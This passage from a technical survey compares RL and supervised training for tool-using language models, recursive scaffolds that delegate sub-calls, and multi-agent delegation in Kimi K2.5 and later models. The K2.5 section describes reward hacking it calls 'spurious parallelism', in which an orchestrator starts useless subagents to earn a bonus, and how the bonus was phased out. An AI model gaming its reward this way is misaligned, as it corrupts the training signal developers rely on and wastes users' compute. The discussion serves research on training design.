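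Zhang and colleagues then compared training methods on the same 5,518 examples. SFT on the calls alone gave 81.5%, and SFT with written reasoning gave 82.7%. Half SFT and half RL gave 83.2%, the same as RL throughout. These results only weakly support RL over SFT, but they count against the common assumption that RL needs a round of SFT first.

### SFT and RL on the same data

*SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?* (Laskar, Fu and Bhushan TN, 2026) made a much broader comparison, with six Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers trained each model on three public data sets, xLAM, ToolACE and Glaive, and on a mixture of them. xLAM consists of single requests, many of which need several calls at once. ToolACE and Glaive also contain many examples in which the model should not call any tool. The RL reward weighted the format at 0.2, the tool's name at 0.3 and the arguments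 at 0.5, with partial credit. Laskar and colleagues also tried a third method, SFT followed by RL, with half of the data used in each stage.

When the training and test examples came from the same data set, SFT was best in 15 of 18 comparisons, RL in two and the combination in one. SFT also improved on the untrained model every time. But this was SFT with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones alone. At 4 billion parameters, Laskar and colleagues also tried SFT on all the weights:

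| Training of the 4-billion-parameter model | xLAM | ToolACE | Glaive |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.6% | 28.1% | 45.3% |
| SFT with LoRA | 88.0% | 30.4% | 47.6% |
| SFT on all weights | 80.4% | 22.8% | 44.1% |
| RL | 83.3% | 25.5% | 46.1% |
| SFT with LoRA, then RL | 84.2% | 29.4% | 42.4% |

In every column, RL does better than SFT that updates all weights but worse than SFT with LoRA. So, at least for this model, whether RL beats SFT depends on how the SFT is done, and researchers in earlier studies may have preferred RL partly because of how they did their SFT.

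RL did better when the test came from a different data set. Laskar and colleagues count RL as best in 29 of 54 such comparisons, SFT in 19 and the combination in 6. On average, RL beat SFT by less than one point. However, 18 of the 54 comparisons use models trained on the mixture, which includes examples from the data set being tested. In the other 36, RL was best in 25 and SFT in 8, and RL beat SFT by an average of 1.4 points.

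That small average combines very large differences in both directions. The 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 68.1% on xLAM before training. SFT on Glaive cut this to 43.5%, while RL on Glaive raised it to 72.8%. But when the 4-billion-parameter model was trained on ToolACE, its xLAM score fell from 76.6% to 41.4% after RL and only to 75.5% after SFT. These results suggest that RL usually preserves more of a model's ability to use unfamiliar tools, but sometimes fails badly. The choice of data matters as much as the method, and the mixture was the safest choice for both SFT and RL.

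All of these tests compare a model's tool call with a reference call. They do not measure whether the model can use the result, recover from an error or stop calling tools when it has enough information. Learning from its own attempts might help a model most with these skills. RL also used far more computation per example, and Laskar and colleagues did not adjust for this.

### Synthetic examples before RL

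Even the smallest model in that comparison scored 66.0% on xLAM before any of this training. Developers now train models to use tools well before RL, mostly on synthetic examples. Language models wrote the requests and reference calls in both xLAM and ToolACE, which covers more than 26,000 tools. Zhang and colleagues took their RL tasks from these two collections. An SFT model therefore imitates the same reference calls that the RL reward checks against, so both methods depend on another model having written those calls correctly.

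Before starting RL on Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model released in July 2025, the Chinese company Moonshot AI fine-tuned it on transcripts of agents using tools. According to the model's technical report, Moonshot collected more than 3,000 real tools from public code repositories and had language models invent over 20,000 more. It then generated agents with different sets of tools, along with tasks and written criteria for success. Language models played the users, a simulator produced the tools' responses, and another model judged each transcript against the criteria. Moonshot kept the transcripts that passed and added some from real coding sandboxes. Other developers introduce such transcripts earlier, during midtraining, as with K2-Horizon.

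Before RL starts, a model of this kind has already seen many examples of choosing a tool, reading its output and calling another. An increase in tool use during RL is therefore weak evidence that RL could have produced the behaviour without those examples. The Fudan experiment is useful here because it left out the fine-tuning stage, although pretraining still included code.

### Whether RL creates an ability or elicits it

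Suppose a model solves a problem in 1% of its attempts. Someone who tries once will probably conclude that the model can't solve it, but with 256 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99^256, or about 92%. If RL then raises the success rate to 60%, the model becomes far more useful, but it could already solve the problem occasionally before RL. Researchers account for such occasional successes with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts.

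Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared pass@k before and after RL for several model families in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The RL-trained models scored higher when k was small, but the original models overtook them as k grew into the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts than its RL-trained version did. During one training run, success at the first attempt on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell. RL seemed to concentrate the model's output on solutions that were already likely, so it produced fewer of the rarer ones that sometimes worked.

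A model can guess a numerical answer if it has enough attempts, so Yue and colleagues checked the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest solvable problems. The base model had at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of 25 school mathematics problems. The results followed the same pattern in programming, where guessing is unlikely to succeed because a solution has to pass a series of tests. The base model also assigned high probability to the trained model's responses, but that analysis covered only two problems.

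Yue and colleagues contrast RL with distillation, which is supervised fine-tuning on solutions from a stronger model. Distillation raised pass@k at every value of k they tried. If this also holds for tool use, the supervised fine-tuning in a recipe like ReTool's is more likely than RL to be the source of any new ability, even though RL raised scores more. But their models worked without tools, and they suggested that interacting with an environment over several turns might take RL further.

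Lin and Xu reply that tools remove the limit. Their proof uses a problem that requires the output of a function that behaves randomly, roughly as a cryptographic hash function does. A model that can call the function always gets the right output, while a model restricted to text has to guess, with a 2^−m chance of getting an m-bit output right. At 256 bits, no feasible number of attempts would be enough. They also argue, more practically, that a program that checks ten million numbers takes a few dozen tokens to write, whereas working through the checks in text would overflow any context window.

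They also trained Qwen3-8B with a Python interpreter on 10,000 mathematics problems and compared it with the text-only model:

| Test | Text, 1 attempt | Python, 1 attempt | Text, 256 attempts | Python, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 63.3% | 78.3% | 90.0% | 96.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 51.8% | 68.4% | 86.7% | 96.7% |
| 512 hard olympiad problems | 35.9% | 51.3% | 68.4% | 82.0% |

The text-only model did not catch up, even after 256 attempts. With Python, 15.4% of the olympiad problems became solvable and 1.8% stopped being solvable. Python's advantage was largest on problems that suit an algorithm, but it was still about 9 points on those that depend mostly on abstract reasoning.

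This is convincing evidence that a model with an interpreter can solve problems that the text-only model can't, but it does not show that RL created the ability. In the proof, both systems contain the same language model, so the whole difference comes from the tool. The experiment changed both the tool and the training, and Lin and Xu did not test the untrained Qwen3-8B with the interpreter, which might have reached the same 82% within 256 attempts. The result is therefore consistent with Yue and colleagues' view that RL only makes a model better at using what it already had.

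### Testing the same model with the same tool

Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) came close to making the missing comparison in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* They tested a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with a search tool before training, after SFT and after RL. Both kinds of training were based on the same 200 questions. Each version attempted every test question 64 times, with up to five rounds of search per attempt. The most demanding questions needed two searches in sequence, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality.

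Of 100 such questions, the original model solved 77 at least once, the RL version 81 and the SFT version 73. The RL version solved five questions that the original never did and failed one that the original had solved. The gap between these two models widened as the number of attempts grew, the reverse of what Yue and colleagues had found. With one attempt, the original model did slightly better than the RL version, at 36.3% against 33.5%. Zhai and colleagues conclude that RL gave up a little reliability for a wider range of solvable questions.

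These counts are too small to support a strong conclusion. If chance alone decided which way each of the six questions went, a split at least as uneven as five to one would occur about 22% of the time. Including the questions that need two separate searches makes the split ten to two, and chance would produce one at least that uneven about 4% of the time. The evidence for a difference between RL and SFT is stronger, with nine questions that only the RL version solved and one that only the SFT version solved. SFT had reduced the variety of the model's searches from about 40 different sequences per question to 15.

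A model that fails a question 64 times may still be able to answer it. If it answers correctly 1% of the time, it will fail all 64 attempts about half the time. The RL version did not learn to chain more searches. Zhai and colleagues explain the gain by saying that RL made the model more likely to use search strategies it already had and better at using the results, a change many people would call elicitation.

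*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) takes a position between the two. It accepts that RL can help create a capability, but attributes the creation to the larger system, in which search, interaction or new information changes what the model can attempt. It classes making rare successes common as elicitation, whichever algorithm is used. This account seems right for the interpreter, which supplies results the model could not have produced itself. But it doesn't specify how rare a behaviour must be before making it common counts as creating it.

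A decisive experiment would test the same model before and after RL, both with and without the tool. The original model would need the same instructions and perhaps a few worked examples, so that it doesn't fail merely because it never closes a code block. It would also need many more attempts, because ruling out a success rate of one in a thousand with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 failures in a row. If RL only elicits abilities the model already has, the original model with the tool should eventually solve nearly everything the trained one does. If RL creates new abilities, the original model should keep failing on some problems, and the key steps in the trained model's solutions should be extremely improbable under the original weights. The experiment would need several training runs to separate either result from luck.

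Neither of the two central experiments provides this evidence. Feng and colleagues report only average accuracy for their untrained model, and the Fudan group does not report how its base model scored with the interpreter before RL.

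## Recursive Language Models, delegation drawn out by a scaffold

Toolformer and the RL experiments changed a model's weights, but a scaffold can also get an unchanged model to delegate. ReDel, a toolkit from 2024, gave GPT-4o a tool for starting subagents. In ReDel's *EMNLP Demo Experiments*, the tool raised the score on questions that draw on many documents from 0.394 to 0.494, and the success rate on a set of web tasks from 16.2% to 20.3%. Both gains were smaller when the delegating model kept its own tools, because it then tended to do too much of the work itself. When the subagents ran on the weaker GPT-3.5, the score on the document questions fell to 0.255, well below GPT-4o's score alone.

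An orchestrator of this kind still has to fit the user's whole request into its context window and write out every subtask. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) removed both limits.

### The prompt as a variable

The scaffold stores the user's prompt, however long, as a variable in a Python programming environment. The model receives only a short description of the prompt, with details such as its length and how to access it. The model writes code, the environment runs it, and the scaffold returns a shortened version of what the code printed. Variables keep their values from one turn to the next. The environment's `llm_query` function sends text to another model and returns the reply. The loop ends when the model gives a final answer or names a variable that contains it.

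At recursion depth 0, the model can run code but has no function for making sub-calls. At depth 1, each sub-call goes to a plain model with no environment of its own, so the called model is a very simple subagent. At greater depths, a called model can have its own environment and delegate again.

In one run that Zhang and colleagues describe, Qwen3-Coder, an open model with 480 billion parameters, received a document with 787 general-knowledge questions, each with a date and a user number. Every question belonged to one of six categories, such as location or abbreviation, but the document didn't state which. The task was to list all pairs of users in which both had at least one question about an abbreviation or an abstract concept. The run went as follows:

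1. The model printed the first 500 characters and a few lines to learn the format.
2. It wrote a function that put 100 lines into a prompt and asked a sub-call to label each question. A loop applied the function to the whole document in eight calls and stored the labels in a variable.
3. Ordinary code then picked out the 131 users with a question in the right categories.
4. Two nested loops paired each of these users with every other, which gives 131 × 130 / 2 = 8,515 pairs, and stored the list.

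The model itself had read only a few lines of the document, and it could have returned all the pairs without writing them out. But the scaffold did not accept the model's attempt to return the list, so the model repeated the labelling several times and finally wrote its own answer, which was wrong.

The second step shows why it matters that the calls happen inside a loop. In simplified form, the code is:

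```
labels = []
for i in range(0, len(lines), 100):
    labels.append(llm_query(task + "\n".join(lines[i:i+100])))
```

These three lines work for eight calls or 8,000. In most scaffolds, the model has to write each call separately, so 8,000 calls would mean 8,000 written requests, and the replies would all go into its context window. For some tasks, the number of calls grows faster than the document. Comparing each of 1,000 entries with every other takes 499,500 comparisons, too many for a model to practically request one by one, but it could start them all with two short loops.

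The same power makes it easy to waste money. Qwen3-Coder at first made thousands of sub-calls for basic tasks, so Zhang and colleagues added a warning to its instructions.

### Separating storage from delegation

Zhang and colleagues tested the scaffold on four benchmarks with Qwen3-Coder and with GPT-5, which used the smaller GPT-5-mini for its sub-calls. CodeQA has 50 multiple-choice questions about code repositories. BrowseComp+ has 150 questions whose answers require combining several of 1,000 documents. OOLONG has 50 questions that depend on labelling nearly every line of a long list. OOLONG-Pairs, which Zhang and colleagues built from OOLONG, has 20 questions about pairs of users like the one above. The table shows scores out of 100 and includes OpenCode, an ordinary coding agent, with the prompt saved as a file.

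| System | CodeQA | BrowseComp+ | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 24.0 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| GPT-5, depth 0 | 58.0 | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| GPT-5, depth 1 | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| GPT-5, depth 3 | 58.0 | 92.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 |
| GPT-5 in OpenCode | 64.0 | 94.0 | 52.0 | 4.8 |
| Qwen3-Coder alone | 20.0 | 0.0 | 36.0 | 0.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder, depth 0 | 66.0 | 46.0 | 43.5 | 17.3 |
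| Qwen3-Coder, depth 1 | 56.0 | 44.7 | 48.0 | 23.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder, depth 3 | 44.0 | 68.7 | 32.0 | 21.1 |

The zeros on BrowseComp+ mean only that the documents, at 6 to 11 million tokens, did not fit into the model's context window.

Much of the gain came without any delegation, as the depth-0 rows show. On OOLONG-Pairs, GPT-5 gained 43.8 points from having the prompt in a variable and being able to run code, another 14.1 from sub-calls and another 18.0 from deeper recursion. When it could run code and search but had the prompt in its context window instead of in a variable, it scored 24.7. On BrowseComp+, storage and code took GPT-5 to 88.0, and sub-calls added only 3.3 points.

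OOLONG is the only test where GPT-5 did worse at depth 0, without sub-calls, than alone and gained 20 points from sub-calls. Code can count labels but can't determine whether a question asks for a person or a place, so without sub-calls the model falls back on keyword rules. Delegation should therefore help most when a task requires understanding every line of a long text, and least when a keyword search can find the few relevant passages.

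Some results count against delegation. Qwen3-Coder scored 66.0 on CodeQA without sub-calls and 56.0 with them, a difference of only five questions out of 50. OpenCode, an ordinary coding agent given the prompt as a file, beat every version of the recursive scaffold on BrowseComp+ and came close on the other tests except OOLONG-Pairs. That setup therefore provides much of the scaffold's benefit.

Alizadeh, Shojaee and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Meet Uncertainty*, reran three of the four tests with and without sub-calls. On CodeQA, the results reversed for both models. Qwen3-Coder now did better with sub-calls (59.8 against 53.8), and GPT-5 did better without them (65.2 against 59.5). These differences are probably mostly noise. GPT-5's 20-point gain on OOLONG, the best result for delegation outside OOLONG-Pairs, shrank to 2.5 points. The strongest evidence for delegation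 in the original tests therefore comes from OOLONG-Pairs, a set of 20 questions that Zhang and colleagues designed themselves. Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that recursion is not the main reason the scaffold works. They got larger gains by having the model make eight attempts and choosing among them by agreement, stated confidence and length.

The value of deeper recursion is also uncertain. GPT-5 improved with depth on OOLONG-Pairs, but Qwen3-Coder got worse on CodeQA and OOLONG. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to its frequent syntax errors, which recur in every environment that a sub-call opens. In *Think, But Don't Overthink*, Wang (2026) tested two other open models on 20 OOLONG questions with shorter texts. Kimi K2 scored 86.6 alone, 60.0 at depth 1 and 55.0 at depth 2. DeepSeek v3.2 scored 0.0, 42.1 and 33.7 in the same settings, but the 0.0 is misleading because the model had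 found the answers and formatted them wrongly. At depth 2, DeepSeek also once gave the magic numbers of nuclear physics instead of the "magic numbers" hidden in the text it was asked about.

*Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) proves that recursion to unlimited depth can, in principle, solve more problems than a single context that the model manages well, for example by summarising, while recursion to a fixed depth cannot. In practice, the limit so far seems to be the errors that build up at each level.

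### How much of the delegation came from the instructions

GPT-5's weights didn't change, so the scaffold elicited the delegation. Its instructions "strongly encouraged" the model to use sub-calls and included sample code for splitting a text and querying a model about each piece. When Zhang and colleagues varied the examples on OOLONG, showing complete runs improved both the score and the model's first attempt at dividing the task, even when the example was unrelated to the task.

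They also tried the scaffold on LongCoT-Mini, a set of hard problems made of many dependent steps. GPT-5.2 solved 38.7% alone and 50.6% in the scaffold. With hints on how to divide the problems, its score in the scaffold rose to 65.6%. People wrote the hints, which told the model to solve nothing itself, to extract a graph of subproblems, and to delegate each one along with the verified answers it depended on. Without the scaffold, similar hints lowered its score to 28.6%. The model could carry out this plan only when it had somewhere to store results and something to delegate to.

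### RLM-Qwen3-8B and training on 1,000 trajectories

Small models did badly in the scaffold at first, partly because they wrote poor code. To train one, Zhang and colleagues ran Qwen3-Coder on 750 long-document tasks, with the much smaller Qwen3-8B answering its sub-calls. They discarded trajectories that scored zero or ended after one turn, which left about 1,000. They then fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on Qwen3-Coder's turns, which took 48 GPU-hours. The resulting model, RLM-Qwen3-8B, was more than three times as fast as the original Qwen3-8B in the same scaffold and beat it on all four tests, with a median relative gain of 28%. The training tasks came from a different benchmark than the tests.

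So little training was enough partly because a sub-call is an ordinary request, which Qwen3-8B could already handle. It only had to learn to orchestrate, and part of that was learning the scaffold's format. In Qwen3-Coder's trajectories, 16% of turns misused the marker for a final answer and 13% misused the one for returning a variable. Correcting these mistakes before training made the trained model much better. Zhang and colleagues do not separate this benefit from any improvement in how the model divides tasks. The 28% gain is therefore good evidence that a small model can learn to work in this scaffold with little training, by imitating a model 60 times its size, but weaker evidence that it learned to delegate well.

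In a follow-up, *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026) used RL to train a 30-billion-parameter model on short tasks, then tested it on versions 2 to 64 times as long. The improvement carried over to the long versions much better in the recursive scaffold than without a scaffold. Code without sub-calls was enough for tasks such as tracing links in a graph, but OOLONG and OOLONG-Pairs needed sub-calls. This supports the distinction between searching a text and understanding every line of it. Because the model was trained in each scaffold, unfamiliarity is less likely to explain the difference. The researchers updated only the orchestrator's part. Other projects have also used RL to train delegation. Kimi K2.5 was trained to run many subagents at once, at depth one, while Recursive Agent Optimization trains a model to delegate to copies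 of itself at greater depth.

### When one agent does as well as several

Several agents use more computation than one, so comparing them with a single attempt by a single agent is unfair. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, audited nine studies with this in mind. In one of them, a single attempt was right 67.0% of the time on average, a debate among five agents 71.5%, and a majority vote over the five agents' first answers, before they had read each other's, 74.7%. The debate itself therefore lowered accuracy by about three points, even though its result was 4.5 points better than a single attempt. Across the studies, multi-agent systems scored 4.2 points lower on average than a single agent with repeated attempts or a matched budget.

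Tran and Kiela (2026) argue on theoretical grounds, in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, that if a single agent has all the material and uses it perfectly, splitting the work can only lose information. This is because a message from one agent to another cannot contain more information about the answer than the material the first agent read. In their experiments, single agents matched or beat multi-agent systems that used the same number of reasoning tokens. The argument also implies that multi-agent systems can catch up when a single agent uses its context badly, which is the problem recursive scaffolds address.

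The evidence on debate is mixed. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) found that debate beat voting by 1.3 points at similar computation on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, whereas Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's own experiment on the same exam found debate 1.5 points behind. These results may not apply to subagents, because debaters all work on the same question while subagents usually work on different parts of a job.

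Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026), in *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, tested subagents of this second kind on building whole programs. On randomly chosen tasks, allowing subagents raised the share of hidden tests passed by 1 to 5 points, at 2.6 to 3.8 times the cost. Two runs of the same setup on the same task differed by about 7 points on average, so the gain is hard to see in any one case. At equal cost, the single agent did as well or better. On one benchmark, a single GPT-5.6 Sol agent reached 67.6% after spending $3, while the version with subagents had not passed any tests for the same amount.

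The gain was larger on 16 hard tasks, where the agents could run a finished copy of the program they were rebuilding. Lyu and colleagues also instructed a single agent, in one extra sentence, to examine this copy thoroughly before writing code and to check its own program against the results.

| Model | Single agent | Change with subagents | Added cost of subagents | Change with the extra sentence |
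|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.4% | +8.8 points | 275% | +6.7 points |
| GPT-6 Sol | 55.5% | +6.0 points | 291% | +0.8 points |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 73.5% | +2.8 points | 176% | −1.5 points |

For GPT-5.6 Sol, most of the benefit seems to have come from extra checking, which a one-sentence instruction could also produce at about 50% higher cost. The newest model worked longer before stopping even without that instruction, and subagents added little.

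Some of the remaining benefit came from starting with an empty context. In runs of many hours, a single agent tended to keep making small edits to the same code. Clearing its conversation every three hours sped up its early progress and helped about as much as adding subagents at the same cost. The clearest exception was a program for displaying differences between files. GPT-5.6 Sol working alone put all 7,728 lines in one file, while the version with subagents wrote 22 files and ended with a clearly higher score at equal cost.

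Programs are hard to divide because their parts depend on each other. *When to Use Subagents* (Yuan, Wu et al., 2026) represents a job as a graph, with a link wherever a later step needs an earlier one, and looks for links whose removal would split the job in two. It found fewer such links in coding than in research and everyday tasks. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a single agent resolved 76.7% of a set of command-line tasks, while three existing multi-agent methods resolved 67.5% to 71.5%. On everyday tasks, the single agent scored 53.6 and two of the three methods beat it. The paper's own method, which starts a subagent only where it predicts a split, scored 71.8. Letting those subagents delegate in turn reduced the score to 66.4 at depth 2 and 63.2 at depth 3.

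Reading is easier to divide among subagents. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents had to review large collections of files. Requiring them to use subagents raised the share of files they opened from 86.9% to 97.3% and the average share of the material they read from 67.0% to 87.3%.

Whether delegation helps depends on the model as well as the task. In *WybeCoder* (2026), where models write programs and prove them correct, splitting the work into subgoals helped Gemini 3 but did worse than a single sequential agent for GPT-5 and two Claude 4.5 models. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) found that a separate planning agent helped weaker models modestly, while a single agent stayed competitive and cost less.

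Current models don't always delegate when they can. Lyu and colleagues' agents used subagents in every run after being told to delegate independent parts "when useful". But in *Singularity-Bench* (2026), where agents built software for running a language model, neither Opus 5.5 nor GPT-6.1 Sol started a subagent when the scaffold merely allowed it. When they had to delegate at least five tasks, Opus 5.5 did better, with an hourly income per GPU of $10.32 instead of $7.31, but GPT-6.1 Sol did much worse, with $2.09 instead of $9.70. GPT-6.1 Sol gave small patches to subagents that had no access to the GPU, and ran only 8 full-length tests, compared with 21 when it worked alone. It had done better alone by rebuilding the central engine, a job it never delegated.

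## Kimi K2.5, a model trained to run many subagents at once

Models often work alone even when a scaffold lets them delegate. Moonshot AI ran into this problem when it used RL to teach delegation to Kimi K2.5, which it released in January 2026 as the successor to Kimi K2. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), Moonshot's technical report, describes the method, parallel-agent reinforcement learning. It trains an orchestrator to divide a task among many subagents, and for part of the training it rewards the orchestrator just for starting subagents.

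### A trained orchestrator and frozen subagents

The orchestrator has web search, a browser, a code interpreter and two tools for delegation. It uses `create_subagent` to name a new subagent and write its standing instructions, and `assign_task` to send that subagent a job. It can assign several jobs at once, and each subagent sends back a single message. In Moonshot's main demonstration, a user gave K2.5 recordings of a video game, 24 hours of play in 32 files, and asked for a web page with a timeline. K2.5 started 32 subagents, one per file, read their written analyses, and then started nine more to cut out short clips.

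During RL, Moonshot updated only the orchestrator. The subagents ran on fixed earlier checkpoints, and Moonshot left their replies out of the loss, like other tool results. *Kimi K2.5* gives two reasons. The first is that a score for the whole task doesn't show which agents did their work well. If six subagents look up the opening years of thirty metro lines and one of them gets a year wrong, a strict checker fails the whole table. Training all the agents on that score would make the five good searches less likely along with the bad one. The table can also be correct even though a subagent made a mistake, because the orchestrator happened to catch it.

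The second reason is that training the orchestrator and its subagents together is unstable. The orchestrator learns what to delegate from how well the subagents do. If they are changing too, a way of dividing the work that failed earlier may now succeed, so the orchestrator has to keep relearning what they can do.

Freezing the subagents also let Moonshot save computation by starting with small ones and switching to larger ones later. The drawback is that the subagents never learn to follow this orchestrator's instructions better or to report back more usefully. (Recursive Agent Optimization trains both sides together.)

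### Three rewards, two of them temporary

The reward for a rollout y on a task x is

r(x, y) = λ₁ · r_parallel + λ₂ · r_finish + r_perf(x, y).

The last term, r_perf, scores the result. The orchestrator earns r_parallel for starting subagents and r_finish for the share of subtasks they complete. λ₁ and λ₂ weight these two bonuses.

Moonshot added r_parallel to prevent what it calls serial collapse, in which the orchestrator falls back on working as a single agent. Like the RL methods described earlier, K2.5's training compares each rollout with the average for the same task, so it can reinforce delegation only when rollouts that delegate score above average. An orchestrator that still delegates badly will probably score lower than one that works alone, so without r_parallel, training would eliminate delegation before the model learned to do it well.

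With that bonus alone, the orchestrator could raise its score by starting many subagents without dividing the task sensibly. Moonshot calls this form of reward hacking "spurious parallelism". The r_finish term makes it less rewarding, since a subagent given a hopeless or meaningless task may never complete it. The orchestrator could still exploit the bonus by assigning trivial tasks that every subagent would finish, such as telling fifty of them to look up today's date.

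Suppose, with invented numbers, that starting subagents is worth 0.2, having them all finish is worth 0.1 and a correct result is worth 1. If the model fails a hard task both alone and with subagents, the attempts score 0 and 0.3, so training makes delegation more likely even though it hasn't yet produced a success. If the model answers an easy question correctly both ways, the attempts score 1.0 and 1.3, so training again makes delegation more likely, even though it didn't improve the result. Moonshot therefore reduced λ₁ and λ₂ to zero during training. Both answers to the easy question then score 1.0, and training makes delegation more likely only where it improves the result.

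### Critical steps

A single agent with unlimited time could still complete many of these tasks, so a reward for success alone gives it little reason to work in parallel. Moonshot therefore limited each rollout by its critical steps, a measure of how long the work takes when subagents run side by side. It divides a rollout into stages. In each stage t, the orchestrator acts and may start a group of subagents, and the stage lasts until the slowest of them finishes:

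critical steps = Σ (S_main,t + max_i S_sub,i,t), summed over all stages t.

S_main,t is the number of steps the orchestrator takes in the stage, usually one, and S_sub,i,t is the number taken by subagent i.

For example, an orchestrator might take one step to start three subagents, which need 10, 12 and 30 steps, and another step to combine their replies. Only the longest subagent counts, so the first stage takes 1 + 30 = 31 critical steps and the second takes 1, for a total of 32. In sequence, the same work would take 2 + 10 + 12 + 30 = 54 steps, so only the parallel version would finish under a limit of 40. Splitting the 10-step job would not lower the count, but splitting the 30-step job into two jobs of 15 would lower it to 17, so the limit favours dividing the work evenly.

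It does not discourage waste. A fourth subagent that spends 25 steps repeating another's search leaves the count at 32, although the total work rises from 54 steps to 79. Moonshot AI's *K2.6 Agent Swarm*, a help page for the next version of the model, warns users that swarm tasks use significantly more of their quota than ordinary agent tasks.

Moonshot also wrote training tasks that a single agent could hardly complete within the limits. Some required searching many independent sources, and others required following several lines of reasoning and combining them only at the end. Other tasks involved analysing long documents or downloading large sets of files. The prompts did not tell the model to work in parallel.

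### How much of the gain came from delegation

Moonshot tested K2.5 on BrowseComp, a set of hard questions that require long web research, and on WideSearch, in which the model must compile large tables of facts. The WideSearch score, item F1, combines the share of required entries that the model found with the share of its entries that were correct.

| Test | One agent | One agent with context management | With subagents |
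|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 60.6 | 74.9 | 78.4 |
| WideSearch | 72.7 | not reported | 79.0 |
| Moonshot's in-house test | 41.6 | not reported | 58.3 |

Subagents appear to add 17.8 points on BrowseComp. But in the score of 60.6 without subagents, every question on which K2.5 overflowed its context window of about 256,000 tokens counts as a failure. The middle column shows the score with a crude remedy, which discards the accumulated history whenever it exceeds a set length. This adds 14.3 points, about four-fifths of the gain, without any delegation. The remaining 3.5 points are based on one run of each setting, and the subagents had a large budget. The orchestrator could take 15 steps and each subagent up to 100.

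Moonshot describes delegation as a form of context management and reports that the version with subagents needed far fewer critical steps than the version that discarded its history. So K2.5 probably got better answers sooner by delegating, but most of the improvement over the plain single agent came from no longer running out of context. Lyu and colleagues' coding agents similarly benefited from having their conversation cleared every few hours.

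The other two tests lack this comparison, so part of their gains may have the same cause. Moonshot designed the in-house test to reward dividing the work, with tasks such as reading more than 100 documents or writing over 100,000 words.

The clearest benefit of subagents is speed. Moonshot measured how long K2.5 took, with and without subagents, to reach a target item F1 on WideSearch. As the target rose from 30% to 70%, the single agent's time grew from about 1.8 to over 7 times a reference value, while the time with subagents stayed between 0.6 and 1.6 times that value. Delegation was therefore 3 to 4.5 times as fast and saved the most time at the highest target, as one would expect when subagents look up many independent facts at once.

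### Whether the delegation emerged

Kimi's launch post for K2.5 describes the limit on critical steps as a way to "force parallel strategies to emerge". The word "emerge" understates how directly Moonshot trained the model to delegate. The company supplied the delegation tools, chose tasks that suit them, limited the time and, for a while, rewarded the model for starting subagents. It added that reward because orchestrators commonly fell back on working alone, so by Moonshot's own account, delegation did not reliably appear without direct encouragement.

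The number of subagents working at once rose during training, along with accuracy. The increase in subagents is only weak evidence that they were useful, since part of the reward was for starting them. The evidence would be stronger if the number had stayed high after the bonuses reached zero, but the report does not give Moonshot's schedule for reducing them.

No reward specified how many subagents to start, when to start them or what roles to give them, so those choices are more likely to be by-products. Still, a model trained on a lot of text about research teams can easily produce a "fact checker" once it has a tool for creating one. Some instructions also encouraged the use of subagents. In the published test settings, the description of `assign_task` states that the model can launch several agents at once "whenever possible". In the video game demonstration, the model's reasoning cites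 a file of standing instructions to use subagents for large videos.

An outside test suggests that K2.5 learned to start subagents better than to use them well. *SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compared ten models as orchestrators on eight kinds of task. K2.5 had the most subagents running at once, but Gemini 3 Flash, which ran a moderate number, saved the most time. K2.5's average score was 32.8, ninth of the ten, while GPT-5.4 led with 50.5. K2.5 came second on two tasks that depend on assigning roles well. But on wide search and downloading batches of files, both of which it had practised in training, it scored only 12.1 and 36.5, compared with 38.7 and 87.8 for GPT-5.4.

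However, the test used a scaffold that was unfamiliar to K2.5. Gao and colleagues did not let the orchestrator search or answer itself, hid part of the task from it, and gave it smaller models from other companies as subagents. Qwen3.5 also ran many subagents at once, so parallel-agent RL isn't the only possible reason for this behavior.

### Kimi K2.6 and K3

Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 in April 2026, again using parallel-agent RL, and raised the limits from 100 subagents and 1,500 steps to 300 subagents and 4,000 steps. In a preview feature, K2.6 could also coordinate people and agents running on other models, and reassign a job when one of them stalled. According to Kimi's announcement, K2.6 scored 83.2 on BrowseComp with context management but no subagents, and 86.3 with subagents. This 3.1-point gap is about the same as K2.5's, despite the higher limits. On WideSearch, K2.6 scored 80.8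 without subagents, more than K2.5 had scored with them. Some of that improvement may come from context management, which only K2.6 had on this test.

The K2.6 help page reports a much larger effect, a rise on BrowseComp from 15.9% to 33.3% with about 40% fewer critical steps. Both percentages are far below either model's published scores, and the page doesn't specify which model or settings produced them, so they are weak evidence about K2.6.

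Kimi K3 followed in July 2026, with 2.8 trillion parameters and a context window of a million tokens. Kimi (2026) reports that it scored 90.4 on BrowseComp as a single agent without context management, and 91.2 when the scaffold condensed its history. K2.5 had needed context management or subagents to get past 60.6. K3 is a stronger model in many ways, so the larger window can't explain the whole improvement. Still, a single K3 agent does better on this benchmark than K2.6 did with its subagents. The announcement gives no BrowseComp score for K3 with subagents.

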